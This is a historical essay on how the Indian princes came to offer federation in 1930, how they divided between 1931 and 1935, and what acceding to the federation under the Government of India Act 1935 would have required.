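Keyes asked to attend the Simla meeting and was refused. He persuaded the Nizam to telegraph his delegates that he would join a federation with proper safeguards, but the message came too late to affect the discussion. Keyes accused the Political Department of sabotage. When the India Office learned in 1936 that Hyderabad had been considering federation in July 1930, R. A. Butler, the Under-Secretary, also suspected that officials in India had hoped to suppress the idea. Ashton offers a simpler explanation, that Irwin and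 the department had already made up their minds about federation and distrusted both Keyes and the Nizam. Even so, they had no good reason to keep London uninformed.

The Chamber's staff produced a different plan. Kailas Haksar and K. M. Panikkar, two directors of its Special Organisation, finished a draft of their book *Federal India* in August. They proposed full self-government for British India, with a federal council to handle only matters common to British India and the states. The Spectator's review of the book, *The Federal Solution* (1930), gives the council's proposed membership as 100 from British India's legislature and 50 from the states. The states would have had a third of the seats with about a fifth of India's population.

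The plan appealed to the Standing Committee mainly on legal grounds. In return for supporting self-government in British India, the rulers would get complete autonomy in their own states and a supreme court to protect it. They had been asking Britain for an independent tribunal since 1918. But Haksar and Panikkar also wanted to temper the rulers' personal discretion with "safe and modifying counsel".

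Sir Mirza Ismail, the chief minister of Mysore, cared much less about paramountcy. In late August he told a conference of South Indian states at Bangalore that he wanted self-governing provinces, a central government responsible to elected representatives, and closer association with the states. He worried about growing opposition to autocracy among the states' subjects, whose own conference was meeting in Bangalore at the same time. He also hoped that federation would relieve Mysore of the heavy tribute it paid Britain.

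Sir Akbar Hydari, the Nizam's finance minister, had been cautious at Simla. He changed his mind partly because the proposals of Haksar, Panikkar and Ismail would all have created a strong elected government for British India, which he thought would threaten Hyderabad. He instead proposed a federation that would abolish British India's central legislature.

In its place, Hydari wanted a small assembly with 36 members from the provinces, 24 from the states and 12 nominated by the Crown. The states' members and the Crown's nominees together would have equalled the provinces' members in number. The Crown would have kept control of defence, foreign affairs, finance, law and order, and relations with the states. The provinces would have received everything else that did not concern the states.

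On the voyage to London, Hydari showed the plan to Sir George Schuster, the finance member of the Government of India. Schuster liked the idea of keeping out popular politicians but told Hydari they would never give up their central legislature. Hydari then agreed to let it survive, provided it had no influence over the federal assembly. The provinces would choose their federal members directly, not from among the politicians in the central legislature.

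### From agreement to public offer

The states sent ten rulers and six ministers or other representatives to London. The delegation included all the members of the Standing Committee, and Irwin had chosen most of the others. On 2 November the delegation agreed that the states should join British India in a federal structure to control common matters jointly. The agreement left open which matters those were, who would control them and what would happen to paramountcy.

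The other delegations soon knew what the states' delegates planned to say. According to Conferencing the International's timeline, *Round Table Conference*, the states' delegates had settled their speeches by 10 November. That day Sapru, who led the Indian Liberals, agreed with Lord Reading, the former Viceroy and now the British Liberals' spokesman on India, that the conference would discuss federation first. The King opened the conference on 12 November, and the debate began on 17 November.

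Sapru spoke first and invited the princes to join an all-India federation. He said they would make the constitution more stable, begin the unification of the country and bring practical experience of defence. Bikaner then accepted in principle, in a speech that Sapru had helped him write.

The Government of India's *Indian Round Table Conference* (1931), the official record of the debates, shows how far the princes had moved since July, when they said at Simla that federation might possibly be the most satisfactory solution. Bikaner now called it "likely to prove the only satisfactory solution". But he also said that the princes would join only of their own free will, and that their final answer would depend on the form of the government and on safeguards for their rights.

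Bikaner wanted a supreme court that could decide disputes over treaty rights, and he wanted any list of common subjects to require the states' consent. He said some princes also wanted a council to advise the Viceroy on the states. Three days later the Maharaja of Nawanagar said more bluntly that the princes would federate if they kept their internal autonomy and Britain remedied their existing grievances, and that a court must first establish what their rights were.

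Outside the conference, the conditions attracted less attention than the offer. The Spectator (1930) said on 22 November that the Government of India's proposals were already out of date. The news from London astonished Irwin, who told his father that he doubted whether the princes realised what they were doing.

### Did the princes act on their own initiative?

Ramusack (2008), in *Federation or integration?*, argues that the British "did not pull the strings" behind the princes' support for federation or their later opposition. Copland (1997), in *A vision splendid*, likewise describes this as perhaps the only time when the princes were at the forefront of Indian politics and had a chance to shape their own future. Ashton, however, says that the initiative for an immediate federation came from Hyderabad and that Keyes was responsible for it, which might suggest that a British officer had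 prompted the princes.

Most of Ashton's evidence fits Ramusack's view. Keyes acted against the wishes of his superiors, who kept him away from Simla and ignored his advice. Haksar, Panikkar and Ismail had their own reasons for proposing federation, and Hydari designed his plan largely in response to their proposals. British policy influenced the princes mainly because Britain's refusal to define paramountcy made them look for another way to limit it.

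It is less clear how much of the initiative came from the rulers themselves. Their ministers and staff devised the plans, and a delegation of sixteen had no power to commit more than 500 other states. Ashton overstates the case when he says that the princes on the Standing Committee reconsidered their relationship with British India purely to subvert paramountcy. Bikaner and his colleagues had favoured a confederation with British India as early as 1918, though they wanted their rights settled first.

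### Why the offer suited the other parties

Sapru had come to London to demand Dominion Status. The Muslim delegates would not support him without guarantees for their community, and a compromise collapsed on 16 November, the day before the debate. Without a united demand from British India, Sapru needed the princes' support to persuade Britain to give up power in India's central government. He wrote to a colleague at the end of the month that "if we leave the States out, we shall get nothing".

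The British Conservatives and Liberals had feared a united demand for Dominion Status, and federation gave them something else to discuss. It also made them more willing to consider Indian ministers at the centre, because the princes would restrain those ministers. Sir Malcolm Hailey, a constitutional adviser in London, wrote to Irwin on 14 November that Britain could go further towards responsible government if the princes had strong representation and the Viceroy could nominate many members. Reading came to share this view. On 11 November he told Ismail that he would support federation but still opposed Dominion Status, and in January he committed the British Liberals to a responsible central government with safeguards.

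Sir Samuel Hoare, a Conservative delegate, argued in a memorandum of 12 December for his party's Business Committee that federation would let Britain concede "a semblance of responsible government" while keeping the realities of control. He was trying to win over his party and may have exaggerated. Sapru could hardly have accepted federation on those terms, since he wanted the states' help to obtain real power for Indian ministers.

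The princes and the British Indian politicians also expected different things to happen inside the states. On 17 November, Bikaner said that the rulers would adapt their governments in their own time and in their own way. M. R. Jayakar, a politician from Bombay who spoke after him, promised not to interfere in the states or insist on impossible terms. But he thought a free British India would lead to free states within ten to twenty years, and he was content to wait.

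Bikaner and Jayakar both wanted a supreme court, but they differed widely over its role. Bikaner wanted it to protect rulers' treaty rights. Jayakar wanted it to also hear disputes between rulers and their subjects, which would have let the people of the states challenge the autonomy that the rulers hoped to secure.

### What the committee did to Hydari's plan

The conference left the details to a sub-committee under Lord Sankey, the Lord Chancellor. Hydari, Ismail, Haksar, Bikaner and Bhopal represented the states on it, and Sapru and Jayakar were among the members from British India. Its interim report of 12 December, printed in *Indian Round Table Conference* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1931), differed greatly from what Hydari had proposed.

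| Question | Hydari's plan | Sub-committee's interim report |
|---|---|---|
| Federal legislature | One assembly of 72 members | Two chambers, with their size still to be decided |
| British India's central legislature | Abolition, or survival as a separate body | No separate body; one legislature for federal subjects and the remaining central business of British India |
| Members from the states | 24, a third of the assembly | Seats in both chambers, with the proportion undecided; the states wanted to choose their own members |
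| Members for the Crown | 12 nominees | Representation in both chambers while any subjects remained reserved |
| Federal subjects | A limited range of common concerns | A provisional list that included railways, customs, salt, currency, posts, banking and trading companies, with a procedure for adding more |

The single legislature was the most serious change for Hydari. He had wanted to abolish British India's central legislature or keep it away from the states, but now the states' members would sit in the same body as British India's politicians. The sub-committee admitted this was anomalous, because the states' members would belong to a legislature that also dealt with purely British Indian business, but it thought two legislatures with two executives would be worse.

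Sapru and his fellow Hindu Liberals wanted a strong federal government, since ministers with few powers would not be worth having. According to Ashton, the sub-committee recommended, largely at their insistence, that the federation should eventually take over income tax, civil and criminal law, and law and order from the Government of India. The Muslim delegates wanted these powers to go to the provinces because they feared a centre with a Hindu majority.

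The sub-committee allowed the states to continue administering many federal subjects themselves, but they would have to follow a common policy, and federal laws would apply in their territory. This was a much closer union than the Nizam had expected. By August 1931 he was insisting that he would join only if Britain promised in writing to keep the "moral and material means" of protecting Hyderabad under its treaties.

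### Bikaner's request to the Prime Minister

The princes of the Standing Committee cared more about stopping British interference than about the design of the legislature, so Hydari's worries did not much trouble them. On 3 December they met Ramsay MacDonald, the Prime Minister. Bikaner told him that the princes could not federate until they knew how paramountcy would apply to them. The Maharaja of Rewa privately dissociated himself from the committee's views because he thought the states would still need unrestricted paramountcy to protect them from agitation in British India.

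At another meeting on 9 January 1931, Bikaner complained that the princes faced "a stone-wall of departmental prejudice" in India. He asked, with the support of Alwar and Patiala, for an eminent lawyer from Britain to work alongside the Political Department. The request suggests that the princes still hoped to get from London what officials in India had refused them for more than a decade.

The Political Secretary in India, Sir Charles Watson, proposed responding with more pressure on the princes. He wrote in January that Britain's reluctance to intervene had increased "irresponsible autocracy" in the states. He thought that if Britain now forced the rulers to improve their subjects' conditions, they might accept an effective federation to escape intervention. Ashton is suspicious of Watson's sudden concern for the subjects because the Political Department had said such things before when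 it wanted to defend its own authority.

In a telegram of 8 December, Irwin warned that if Britain promised never to transfer the states to an Indian government, and also made large concessions on paramountcy, the princes would no longer need federation. Britain therefore had good reason to wait until Bikaner had joined before settling these matters, though he wanted them settled first. The talks on paramountcy that Irwin had promised at Simla did not take place when the princes returned, because the Standing Committee itself asked to postpone them.

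## How did the princes divide between 1931 and 1935?

The princes who offered to federate in November 1930 were quarrelling within months. They fought first over the leadership of the Chamber, then over whether the states should enter a federation separately or as a group. In 1932 they also disagreed about paramountcy, Britain's power over them. Some wanted a tribunal to limit it, while others wanted Britain to keep it because they feared Indian politicians more. When rulers and ministers met at Bombay in February 1935, they agreed that the British bill was unacceptable as it stood, though they still said they favoured federation.

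### Patiala loses the Chancellorship

The Standing Committee had put off its talks on paramountcy, partly because Lord Irwin was due to leave India in April 1931 but mainly, according to Ashton, because of ill feeling among its members. Bikaner and Patiala had worked together for ten years without liking each other, and Patiala resented Bikaner's reputation as the abler statesman. In March 1931 Bikaner supported the Nawab of Bhopal for Chancellor, and Bhopal narrowly defeated Patiala, the incumbent.

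(Lists of Chancellors conflict for the next two years. Ashton, who used the Chamber's printed proceedings, has Bhopal in office from March 1931, the ruler of Nawanagar from March 1932 and Patiala again from March 1933. The Spectator's *India*, a note on the princes' session at Bombay in July 1931, also has Bhopal presiding, so a list that starts Nawanagar's term in 1931 is probably wrong.)

On 15 June Patiala published a pamphlet against the federal plan that his delegation had helped to launch in London. He called the plan a "radical innovation" that subverted the states' institutions. He proposed instead to enlarge the Chamber into a "Union of States", whose Standing Committee would confer with a committee of British India's legislature on common concerns. He attributed his change of mind to recent dramatic changes in the political situation, but The Spectator complained that he did not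 specify them.

Apart from the lost election, Patiala had reason to worry about a legislature full of British Indian politicians. In February 1930 the All-India States' People's Conference, which campaigned for the rulers' subjects, had published an *Indictment of Patiala* condemning his extravagance and personal conduct. After that, officials had to make special arrangements to keep him away from hostile crowds whenever he left his state. In March 1931 Irwin had made an agreement with Gandhi that suspended civil disobedience and brought Congress into the next London conference.

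Bikaner answered him in public. According to the Spectator's *India* (1931), the reply had removed the danger of a serious split, since the eight principal states, with half the people of all the states, were committed to federation in principle. The Star (Christchurch) (1931) listed them as Hyderabad, Mysore, Travancore, Kashmir, Gwalior, Jaipur, Baroda and Jodhpur, and put their population at 40.4 million, out of 80.8 million in all the states. But "committed" was too strong, as Ashton finds that none of the princes took any further step towards joining in the year after the first London conference.

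In July the princes' meeting at Bombay rejected Patiala's plan, and he partly withdrew it. By August he had another one.

### The confederation scheme

Patiala's partner this time was his cousin, the Maharaj Rana of Dholpur. They took their main idea from Sir Prabhashankar Pattani, regent of Bhavnagar in Kathiawar, who had recommended it at the first London conference. Pattani argued that the states could make British India take account of them if they stood together, and that a state which joined alone would be "swallowed up".

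Under the confederation scheme, the states would enter as a group, and an enlarged Chamber of Princes would act as an electoral college to choose all their members of the federal legislature. Federal ministers would answer to that legislature only on matters strictly common to the states and British India. Under the plan drafted in London, each ruler would instead decide for himself whether to join, and a large state could expect to pick its own representatives.

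The smaller states liked the scheme, and their main spokesmen were the Chief of Sangli and the Raja of Sarila. There were far too many small states for each to have a seat in a federal legislature, but votes in an enlarged Chamber would at least let them influence who sat there. Ashton thinks Patiala took up their cause largely to win back the Chancellorship.

They also demanded individual seats in the Chamber, which alarmed the larger states. The 127 states that shared twelve elected members had only about 12 per cent of the people, but with a seat and a vote each they could have outvoted the other 108. In a circular of 11 July, Bikaner warned the smaller states that if they persisted, the larger states would seek extra votes in the Chamber and in both federal houses.

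Dholpur had a different motive. His state bordered the British Indian district of Agra, and he dreaded democratic propaganda spreading from there. The Maharaja of Rewa had the same worry. Allahabad was less than a hundred miles from his state, and in 1930 some of his nobles had tried to bring in the Congress leader Jawaharlal Nehru to mediate a dispute. Yet Rewa did not join the confederation party. He had long resented that a few princes in the Chamber claimed to speak for everyone, and an electoral college would have given those princes power over his state's representation.

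The Nizam of Hyderabad might have liked the scheme's narrow federal powers, but he objected to the Chamber for the same reason as Rewa. Mysore, Baroda and Travancore would not accept an electoral college either, and Udaipur, Jodhpur and Jaipur had always kept their distance from the Chamber. So the states that could have made a confederation strong were the least willing to join. Pattani's argument for standing together was good, but it appealed most to rulers with little strength to contribute.

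The quarrel reached London when the second Round Table Conference opened in September 1931. The official proceedings show that Patiala and Nawanagar sent substitutes, while Dholpur and Rewa joined the committee working on the federal structure. Sir Samuel Hoare, who had become Secretary of State in a new coalition government in August, found his talks with the princes depressing. "We have scarcely a friend amongst them," he wrote to Lord Willingdon, the new Viceroy, on 2 October. The princes talked as if Britain would certainly leave India within five years. Willingdon replied that he had spent his first five months persuading them that a "Gandhi Raj" was not imminent.

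Even Bhopal, who supported federation, had complained to Willingdon in August that the people of British India were gaining new powers by agitation, while the princes could not get Britain to ratify rights their treaties had secured a century earlier.

### Nawanagar and the customs line

Hoare wanted to reassure the princes quickly and cheaply. He suggested sending one of their disputes with the Government of India to arbitration, and he had the ruler of Nawanagar in mind.

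Nawanagar had a port, Bedi Bander, on the Kathiawar coast. In 1917 the government stopped operating the Viramgam Line, a customs barrier between Kathiawar and British India. From then on the ruler kept all the duty he collected at his port, even on goods bound for British India. He extended the port, and his customs receipts rose from Rs 10.49 lakhs in 1922–23 to Rs 78.90 lakhs in 1926–27. (A lakh is 100,000, and a lakh of rupees was worth about £7,500, so receipts rose from roughly £79,000 to £590,000.) In 1927 the government restored the barrier and limited him to Rs 2 lakhs a year, about £15,000, of the duty on goods that went on into British India.

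The ruler said that in 1917 the government had assured him it would do nothing to hinder the port's capacity. The government answered that the assurance allowed it to reconsider if any Kathiawar state developed a port that could draw more seaborne trade than British Indian ports. The cap applied only to goods in transit, and in 1932 Nawanagar was still retaining about Rs 44 lakhs in customs, so it did not ruin him. But the government had interpreted its own promise in a dispute over revenue it stood to gain, and he became the keenest advocate of arbitration in disputes where the Government of India was both a party and the judge.

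At the end of 1931 the government appointed a court of arbitration under the British judge Lord Dunedin. Hoare had expected such a gesture to do far more good than the size of the dispute would suggest. But in February 1932 the ruler denounced federation as dangerous and called for a return to the Simon Commission's 1930 proposal for a consultative Council of Greater India. About fifty Kathiawar princes, meeting at Rajkot that month, endorsed his view.

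Ashton says the ruler was using his dispute to make trouble over federation, but his conduct can be read more sympathetically. He had been granted one court as a favour, which gave him no right to another. Customs were also on the provisional list of federal subjects, so a federal government would have the same reason as the existing one to want his port's revenue. It would also answer to politicians from British India. He came to insist on protection against both the paramount power and the future federal government before he would consider joining.

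His legal adviser, L. F. Rushbrook Williams, gave Hoare another explanation of the Rajkot vote. Many of the small states, he wrote, had only just realised that princes like Bikaner and Bhopal were committing them to arrangements without consulting them, and they feared that the embrace of a federation might be "octopus like". Rushbrook Williams was working for the other side, but the small states' support for confederation the year before suggests he was right about their mood.

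### The truce of March 1932 and the British letters

Bikaner and Bhopal now had to come to terms with their opponents. In March 1932 the princes agreed that a committee of their ministers should try to reconcile the rival schemes. Bikaner and Patiala also agreed that neither they nor their respective allies, Bhopal and Dholpur, would stand for Chancellor that year. This kept the peace between the two men but made it possible for Nawanagar, by then the most determined opponent of federation, to become Chancellor.

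That was awkward for Hoare, because the general election of October 1931 had produced a huge majority of Conservative MPs, who would accept Indian ministers in the central government only within a federation that included many princes. On 3 March he wrote to Lord Lothian, who was in India as chairman of a committee on the franchise, that the princes must "almost at any price" adjourn rather than say no at the Chamber's coming session. He sent similar letters to members of a second committee, which was studying the states' finances.

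Sir John Davidson, the chairman of the finance committee, acted on this with his colleague Lord Hastings. On the evening of 30 March Davidson wrote to Nawanagar and Bikaner, timing the letters to arrive the following afternoon, while the Standing Committee was drafting its resolution on federation. He warned Bikaner that nothing could be worse than giving the princes' friends in England the impression that the princes were slow to act or would never agree. Hastings confessed to Hoare that it had been a "really rather dreadful intrusion". Davidson never told Willingdon about the letters.

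On 1 April the Chamber resolved that the states would join an all-India federation if the Crown guaranteed that:

- the constitution would contain the necessary safeguards;
- rights under treaties, sanads and engagements would remain "inviolate and inviolable";
- the states' sovereignty and internal independence would stay intact, and the Crown's obligations to them would not change.

Ashton treats the resolution as the result of Davidson's warning. The timing supports him, although Bikaner needed no persuading, and the princes had been attaching similar conditions since 1930. The letters probably mattered most in keeping Nawanagar and his supporters from refusing outright. They are also an exception to Ramusack's judgement that the British did not direct the princes' position on federation, since two British visitors tried to do so, though without the Viceroy's knowledge.

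In November 1931 Willingdon had called it dangerous to make reform in British India wait for federation, because that left India's fate to the discretion of the states. By the end of March 1932 he accepted that Parliament would allow nothing else, and he read the resolution as a sign that the princes now thought some form of federation inevitable.

Officials at the India Office worried about the second condition. On 10 March, in the long-delayed talks on paramountcy, Bhopal had proposed a formula to Willingdon. Under this formula, if the states claimed that a proposed policy infringed their treaty rights in any matter affecting both them and British India, the Viceroy would try to negotiate an agreement. If he failed, he would appoint an impartial tribunal, whose decision would be final. The officials concluded from the formula and the resolution that the Standing Committee wanted the Crown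 to protect the states even against the federal government. A ruler could then have handed over customs to the federation and still asked the Viceroy to block a federal customs law.

According to Ashton, Bikaner and Bhopal had accepted this in return for peace with Nawanagar. Bikaner and Bhopal mainly wanted protection against the Political Department. They also hoped for high office in a federal government, and Bikaner was said to want the defence ministry.

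### Simla, September 1932

Hoare told Willingdon to hold a larger conference and to make clear that the paramount power would not protect the states in federal subjects. Nawanagar tried to prevent further talks. In July he urged the Standing Committee to tell London that the princes could not federate until Britain met their views on the "false doctrine of paramountcy". In August he told Hoare that the princes would not even continue negotiating without a settlement, and asked to move the discussions to London. Hoare's committee on India called this attempted blackmail. Nawanagar had not consulted Bikaner, Bhopal or Patiala. The three jointly announced that they would keep discussing the federal scheme, but would not enter a federation until Britain had settled paramountcy to their satisfaction.

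By this time the princes disagreed on two separate questions, and a ruler's answer to one did not predict his answer to the other.

| Ruler | How to associate with British India | What to do about paramountcy |
|---|---|---|
| Bikaner and Bhopal | Federation, with states joining individually | Limit it through a tribunal with binding powers |
| Patiala, in 1931 | Confederation through an enlarged Chamber | Limit it |
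| Nawanagar, in 1932 | A consultative council | Limit it, and secure protection against a federal government too |
| Rewa | Against any scheme that gave the Chamber control | Keep it unrestricted |
| Hyderabad | Federation, with a British guarantee of protection | Keep it strong, but not for use inside Hyderabad |

Representatives of twenty-five states met Willingdon at Simla from 20 to 22 September. The states included Hyderabad, Mysore, Baroda, Travancore and the three great Rajputana states that had avoided the Chamber, but not Nawanagar or Patiala.

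With Nawanagar absent, the conference unanimously accepted Hoare's position on federal subjects. A Federal Court would settle disputes between the states and British India, and the losing side could appeal to the Privy Council in London. The princes thus gave up the idea that the Crown would protect them from the federation in matters they had transferred to federal control.

They argued for much longer about everything else, where Britain would still deal with each state as the paramount power. Bikaner and Bhopal wanted an independent tribunal to decide whether Britain had violated a ruler's treaty rights, and its decision to bind the Crown. Leading princes had been asking for such a tribunal since 1918.

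Rewa and Sir Akbar Hydari, for Hyderabad, opposed it just as strongly. They said that people in British India were openly attacking autocratic government, and that it would be suicidal for the princes to weaken the one power that could protect them. Rewa accepted that he would never be completely independent at home. The Nizam had not accepted that, but he was more afraid of British India than of the Resident. They argued that Britain could not easily protect a prince if it lost the power to overrule him. Willingdon added that the British government was unlikely ever to put the Crown under the ruling of an outside body.

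Bikaner and Bhopal had to give way. Under the revised formula, the government would have to refer justiciable disputes (those suitable for a court to decide) to a tribunal, but the Viceroy could reject the tribunal's advice. This was a small advance on the 1920 procedure, because he would now have to allow a hearing.

The Standing Committee had assumed that the Nizam, who had claimed equality with the British government in 1925, would be the first to want limits on paramountcy, so Hydari's opposition was an unpleasant surprise. Willingdon noticed that many princes resented the committee as a "very close corporation" under Bikaner, Bhopal and Patiala. Ashton calls the conference a turning point, after which the committee lost the influence it had monopolised for a decade.

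### The withdrawals of 1933

When the third Round Table Conference opened in London in November 1932, the only prince present was the Raja of Sarila, who represented the small states. Patiala's extravagance had brought his state close to financial collapse, and he had to stay in India. He asked Bikaner and Bhopal to stay too, for the sake of his reputation, and they agreed. The rulers sent ministers instead, and Hoare's first impression was that these ministers had firm instructions not to commit their rulers too far.

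The ministers exposed another division, over seats in the federal upper house. The larger states wanted fewer than 200 members, with seats in proportion to population and importance. The medium-sized states wanted more than 250, so that each of the 108 princes with his own place in the Chamber could have a seat. In 1931 the medium-sized states had resisted the small states' demand for individual representation, but now they were making much the same demand against the largest states.

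In March 1933 the British government published its proposals in a White Paper. Willingdon had explained them beforehand to some fifty princes and ministers at Delhi, and regretted doing so because he found his audience hopelessly divided by jealousies. At the Chamber's session later that month, the princes again said they would join the federation only if their rights were safeguarded. The Evening Post's *India's Princes* (1933) reports that Bikaner urged them not to reject the scheme and told them the growth of democracy would not threaten their sovereignty.

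Bhopal, Kashmir, Kolhapur and Travancore then gave notice that they intended to leave the Chamber. The ruler of Nawanagar died in April. Patiala became Chancellor again, but in Ashton's view his Standing Committee, apart from Bikaner, was mostly nonentities. Willingdon thought the Chamber was "moribund" as a representative body. Hoare kept pressing him for an assurance that the princes would join the federation. Willingdon replied that none of them would give one until the bill was law and they could see exactly where they stood, and that this was reasonable.

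British attempts to persuade the princes could easily go wrong. That March, Willingdon told a conference of political officers to make sure the princes understood the consequences of staying out. Colonel Wilberforce-Bell, who supervised the Deccan states, told his rulers that people would call them reactionary if the scheme failed because of them. Two visiting Conservative MPs heard of it, and his superiors reprimanded him. In Britain the "diehards", the Conservatives who opposed Indian responsibility at the centre, used the episode as proof that officials were bullying the princes.

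### The Bombay meeting and Churchill

A prince who disliked the scheme was useful to the diehards, whose leading speaker was Winston Churchill, and Patiala encouraged them. In April 1934 he and the rulers of Dholpur, Panna, Jhalawar and Bahawalpur wrote to the Conservative MP John Courtauld about the Chamber's attitude to federation. Churchill's papers include a copy of the letter (Churchill Archives Centre, 1934). Willingdon suspected that Patiala expected honours in return for opposing the reforms.

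Ashton thinks Patiala had a more political motive by 1935. Campaigners for the states' subjects had been pressing Congress to support them, and late in 1934 the Congress president, Rajendra Prasad, criticised the federal plan for leaving the princes' autocracy untouched. Patiala replied in the Chamber in January 1935 by attacking democracy as a "discredited political theory".

On 25 February 1935 princes and ministers met at Bombay to consider the Government of India Bill and a draft Instrument of Accession, the document in which a ruler would list the subjects he was handing over. They had before them a critical report from a committee of ministers under Hydari. They resolved that the drafts departed from earlier agreements, did not secure the states' "vital interests", and were unacceptable without changes on fundamental points.

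The next day, Churchill moved in the Commons to suspend work on the bill. "It is clear that the federal scheme is dead," he said, according to Hansard (1935), the record of Parliament's debates. He had found a real weakness in the government's case, because Hoare had argued for years that responsible central government depended on federation, which in turn depended on the princes. Churchill said that if they withdrew, the government should go back to the Simon Commission's plan for the provinces.

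Churchill also claimed that the princes had made their original offer in a bargain with Congress and other advanced politicians, and were retreating because those politicians had changed their minds. This was inaccurate, because Congress had boycotted the first conference, and Tej Bahadur Sapru, who helped Bikaner with his speech there, was a Liberal.

Hoare admitted that the resolution had surprised him, since days earlier he had told the House that only details remained in dispute. He denied breaking any agreement and said that the differences could be adjusted. But he refused to let each ruler accept only the provisions he chose, because India might then have scores of different constitutions. He said he had understood that the princes wanted their treaties kept out of the bill so that a Federal Court could not interpret them, and he promised a solemn assurance outside it.

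Two days later Churchill quoted speeches from the private Bombay meeting. He explained on 5 March that the *Morning Post*, a newspaper hostile to the bill, had given him an advance copy (Hansard, 1935). Sir C. P. Ramaswami Aiyar, one of the ministers quoted, said that as far as he knew, nobody had taken the speeches down. Hydari said that he had never seen any record of his speech, and that he had ended it by declaring himself a strong supporter of federation. Neither man showed that the reports were false, and another MP pointed out that the printed version of Hydari's speech ended with much the same declaration.

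Ashton says that Patiala sent Churchill news of the resolution through Madhava Rao, whom he calls the editor of the *Morning Post*, but the editor was H. A. Gwynne. The Churchill Archives Centre (1935) lists a letter in which Gwynne sent Churchill a copy of a letter from Patiala, dated 27 February, on the princes' rejection of the bill. The newspaper also printed the speeches as a sixteen-page pamphlet. Another Churchill Archives Centre entry shows that Churchill circulated it to MPs.

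The princes were still trying to amend the bill. The Ashburton Guardian's *Reforms in India* (1935) reported that in March Patiala, Bikaner and Bhopal, the main rivals of 1931, together handed Willingdon a long memorandum asking for the changes discussed at Bombay. That month Hoare published the princes' criticisms, with the government's comments, in a 45-page White Paper, in which the princes said they did not "resile" from their original decision to enter a federation. The Spectator's *The Indian Princes' Misgivings* (1935) judged that Hoare's assurances should satisfy them on most points, and that a meeting between the bill's drafters and the states' lawyers could deal with other doubts.

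Churchill was wrong to claim that the princes had rejected federation, but Hoare was too quick to treat their objections as matters of drafting. In *The Indian States Under the Government of India Act, 1935*, Singh, a judge in Dholpur's high court, quotes the princes' argument that accession should be a two-sided treaty. If they gave up part of their sovereignty, they expected the Crown to accept an obligation to preserve the rest. Singh also quotes the Secretary of State's reply to an earlier objection from the states. The government held that a federation, unlike an alliance, needed an "organic connection" between its members and a central authority.

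The diehards attacked again in the Commons on 20 March. Hoare said the princes' criticisms looked formidable but could be met, although the British Wireless report *India Government Bill* noted that two points remained difficult. In April The Spectator (1935) observed that two months of debate in Parliament had not won Churchill a single extra vote. The bill became law in August 1935, and Britain could then ask each ruler to sign.

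## What would joining the federation have required?

A ruler who wanted to join the federation had to sign an Instrument of Accession listing the subjects on which the federal legislature could make laws for his state. Under the *Government of India Act, 1935*, the provinces of British India would enter automatically, but the federation could not begin until enough rulers had signed. Together, they had to be entitled to at least 52 of the states' 104 seats in the upper house, and their states had to contain at least half of the states' total population.

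The conditions on population and seats were separate. Eight large states had more than half the people but only 23 of the seats, so the federation also needed many medium-sized and small states to join.

### How a state would enter

Section 5 of the Act allowed the King to proclaim the Federation of India only if the rulers met both conditions and both Houses of Parliament chose to request it. The federation would include the eleven provinces with governors and the smaller territories under chief commissioners, such as Delhi, none of which could refuse to join, along with every state whose ruler had acceded.

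Under section 6 of the Government of India Act 1935, a ruler, or a regent governing for him, had to sign an Instrument of Accession, which also bound his heirs. In it, he agreed to let the federal authorities exercise in his state the functions it gave them, and promised to make sure the relevant parts of the Act took effect there. The state joined only when the King accepted the Instrument. A ruler could make the Instrument conditional on the federation beginning by a certain date.

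A ruler would have found it hard to undo this decision. He could later sign a supplementary Instrument, but only to give the federation more power, and section 6 had no procedure for leaving. Waiting was easier, because a ruler could apply to join during the federation's first twenty years without the approval of the federal legislature. After that, both chambers had to support his request. A ruler with doubts could therefore let others join first, though the federation would never begin if too many waited.

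In October 1935, Sir Walter Monckton, the Nizam's legal adviser, observed that few rulers even recognised that federation meant a loss of sovereignty, according to Ashton.

### Choosing the subjects

A ruler could leave out any subject on the federal list, accept it in full, or accept it with a limitation, meaning a condition that restricted federal power. For a ruler with a port, the choices on customs would have worked as follows.

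| What the ruler put in his Instrument | What would happen in his state |
|---|---|
| Nothing about customs | Federal customs laws would not apply |
| Customs, without a limitation | Federal customs laws would apply and override the state's own |
| Customs, on condition that he kept some of the revenue | Federal customs laws would apply, but only subject to that condition |

Limitations could also restrict what federal officials did in the state. A ruler's own officers would continue to deal with a federal subject unless a federal law excluded them. The ruler could also use the Instrument to require an agreement that his officers would administer federal laws. The Governor-General could then inspect their work and give the ruler directions if it did not follow federal policy.

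The Act also let a ruler exclude his state from the procedure for settling disputes over rivers and other water supplies. The federal legislature could not make a law for his state merely to carry out a treaty with a foreign country, unless he consented.

In practice, British ministers would decide whether a ruler's limitations were acceptable. Section 6 formally left the decision to the King, who could refuse any Instrument and had to refuse one whose terms appeared to him "inconsistent with the scheme of Federation". The section did not specify which limitations were inconsistent or how many subjects a ruler could leave out, and it gave rulers no appeal if Britain rejected their terms. In September 1935 the Political Department planned to tell the rulers that they would have to accept a minimum number of subjects.

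Once the federation existed, nobody could have challenged the validity of an Instrument of Accession that the King had accepted. This would have suited a ruler who had bargained well, because neither Indian ministers nor judges could have reopened his terms. But it also meant that the politicians of British India would have had no formal say in the exemptions of states with which they would share a government.

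The rulers also had some protection against later changes to the constitution. The Second Schedule to the *Government of India Act 1935* listed the provisions that Parliament could amend without affecting a state's accession. The list excluded the number of the states' seats, the way rulers filled them, and the Governor-General's control of defence and foreign affairs. If Parliament had later given Indian ministers control of defence, rulers could have argued that the change released them from the federation. Accession would therefore have given the princes some influence over British India's progress towards Dominion Status.

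### The rulers' seats

The upper house, the Council of State, was to have up to 260 members, with 156 from British India and as many as 104 from the states. The lower house, the Federal Assembly, was to have up to 375, with 250 from British India and as many as 125 from the states. The states would have had 40 per cent of the seats in the upper house and a third in the lower, although they had only about two-ninths of India's people.

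The rulers would choose all the states' members of the federal legislature. A ruler with his own seat in the Council of State would appoint someone for nine years, and he could appoint himself. States that shared a Council seat would usually take turns filling it for a year each, while those that shared an Assembly seat would choose a member jointly. Voters in British India would directly elect most of its Council members, and the provincial legislatures would choose most of its Assembly members.

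The people of the states had no right to vote for any of these members. In September 1931 the Congress Working Committee had instructed Gandhi to insist on elected representatives from the states and on a supreme court to protect their subjects' fundamental rights, but the Act provided neither.

The distribution of seats in the Council of State favoured the medium-sized states. Hyderabad had one seat for every 2.9 million people, while Bikaner had one for every 468,000 and Kalat, in Baluchistan, had two for a population of 342,101. But the medium-sized states had not won the 108 separate seats they asked for in 1932. Only 44 states had seats of their own, and the rest had to share.

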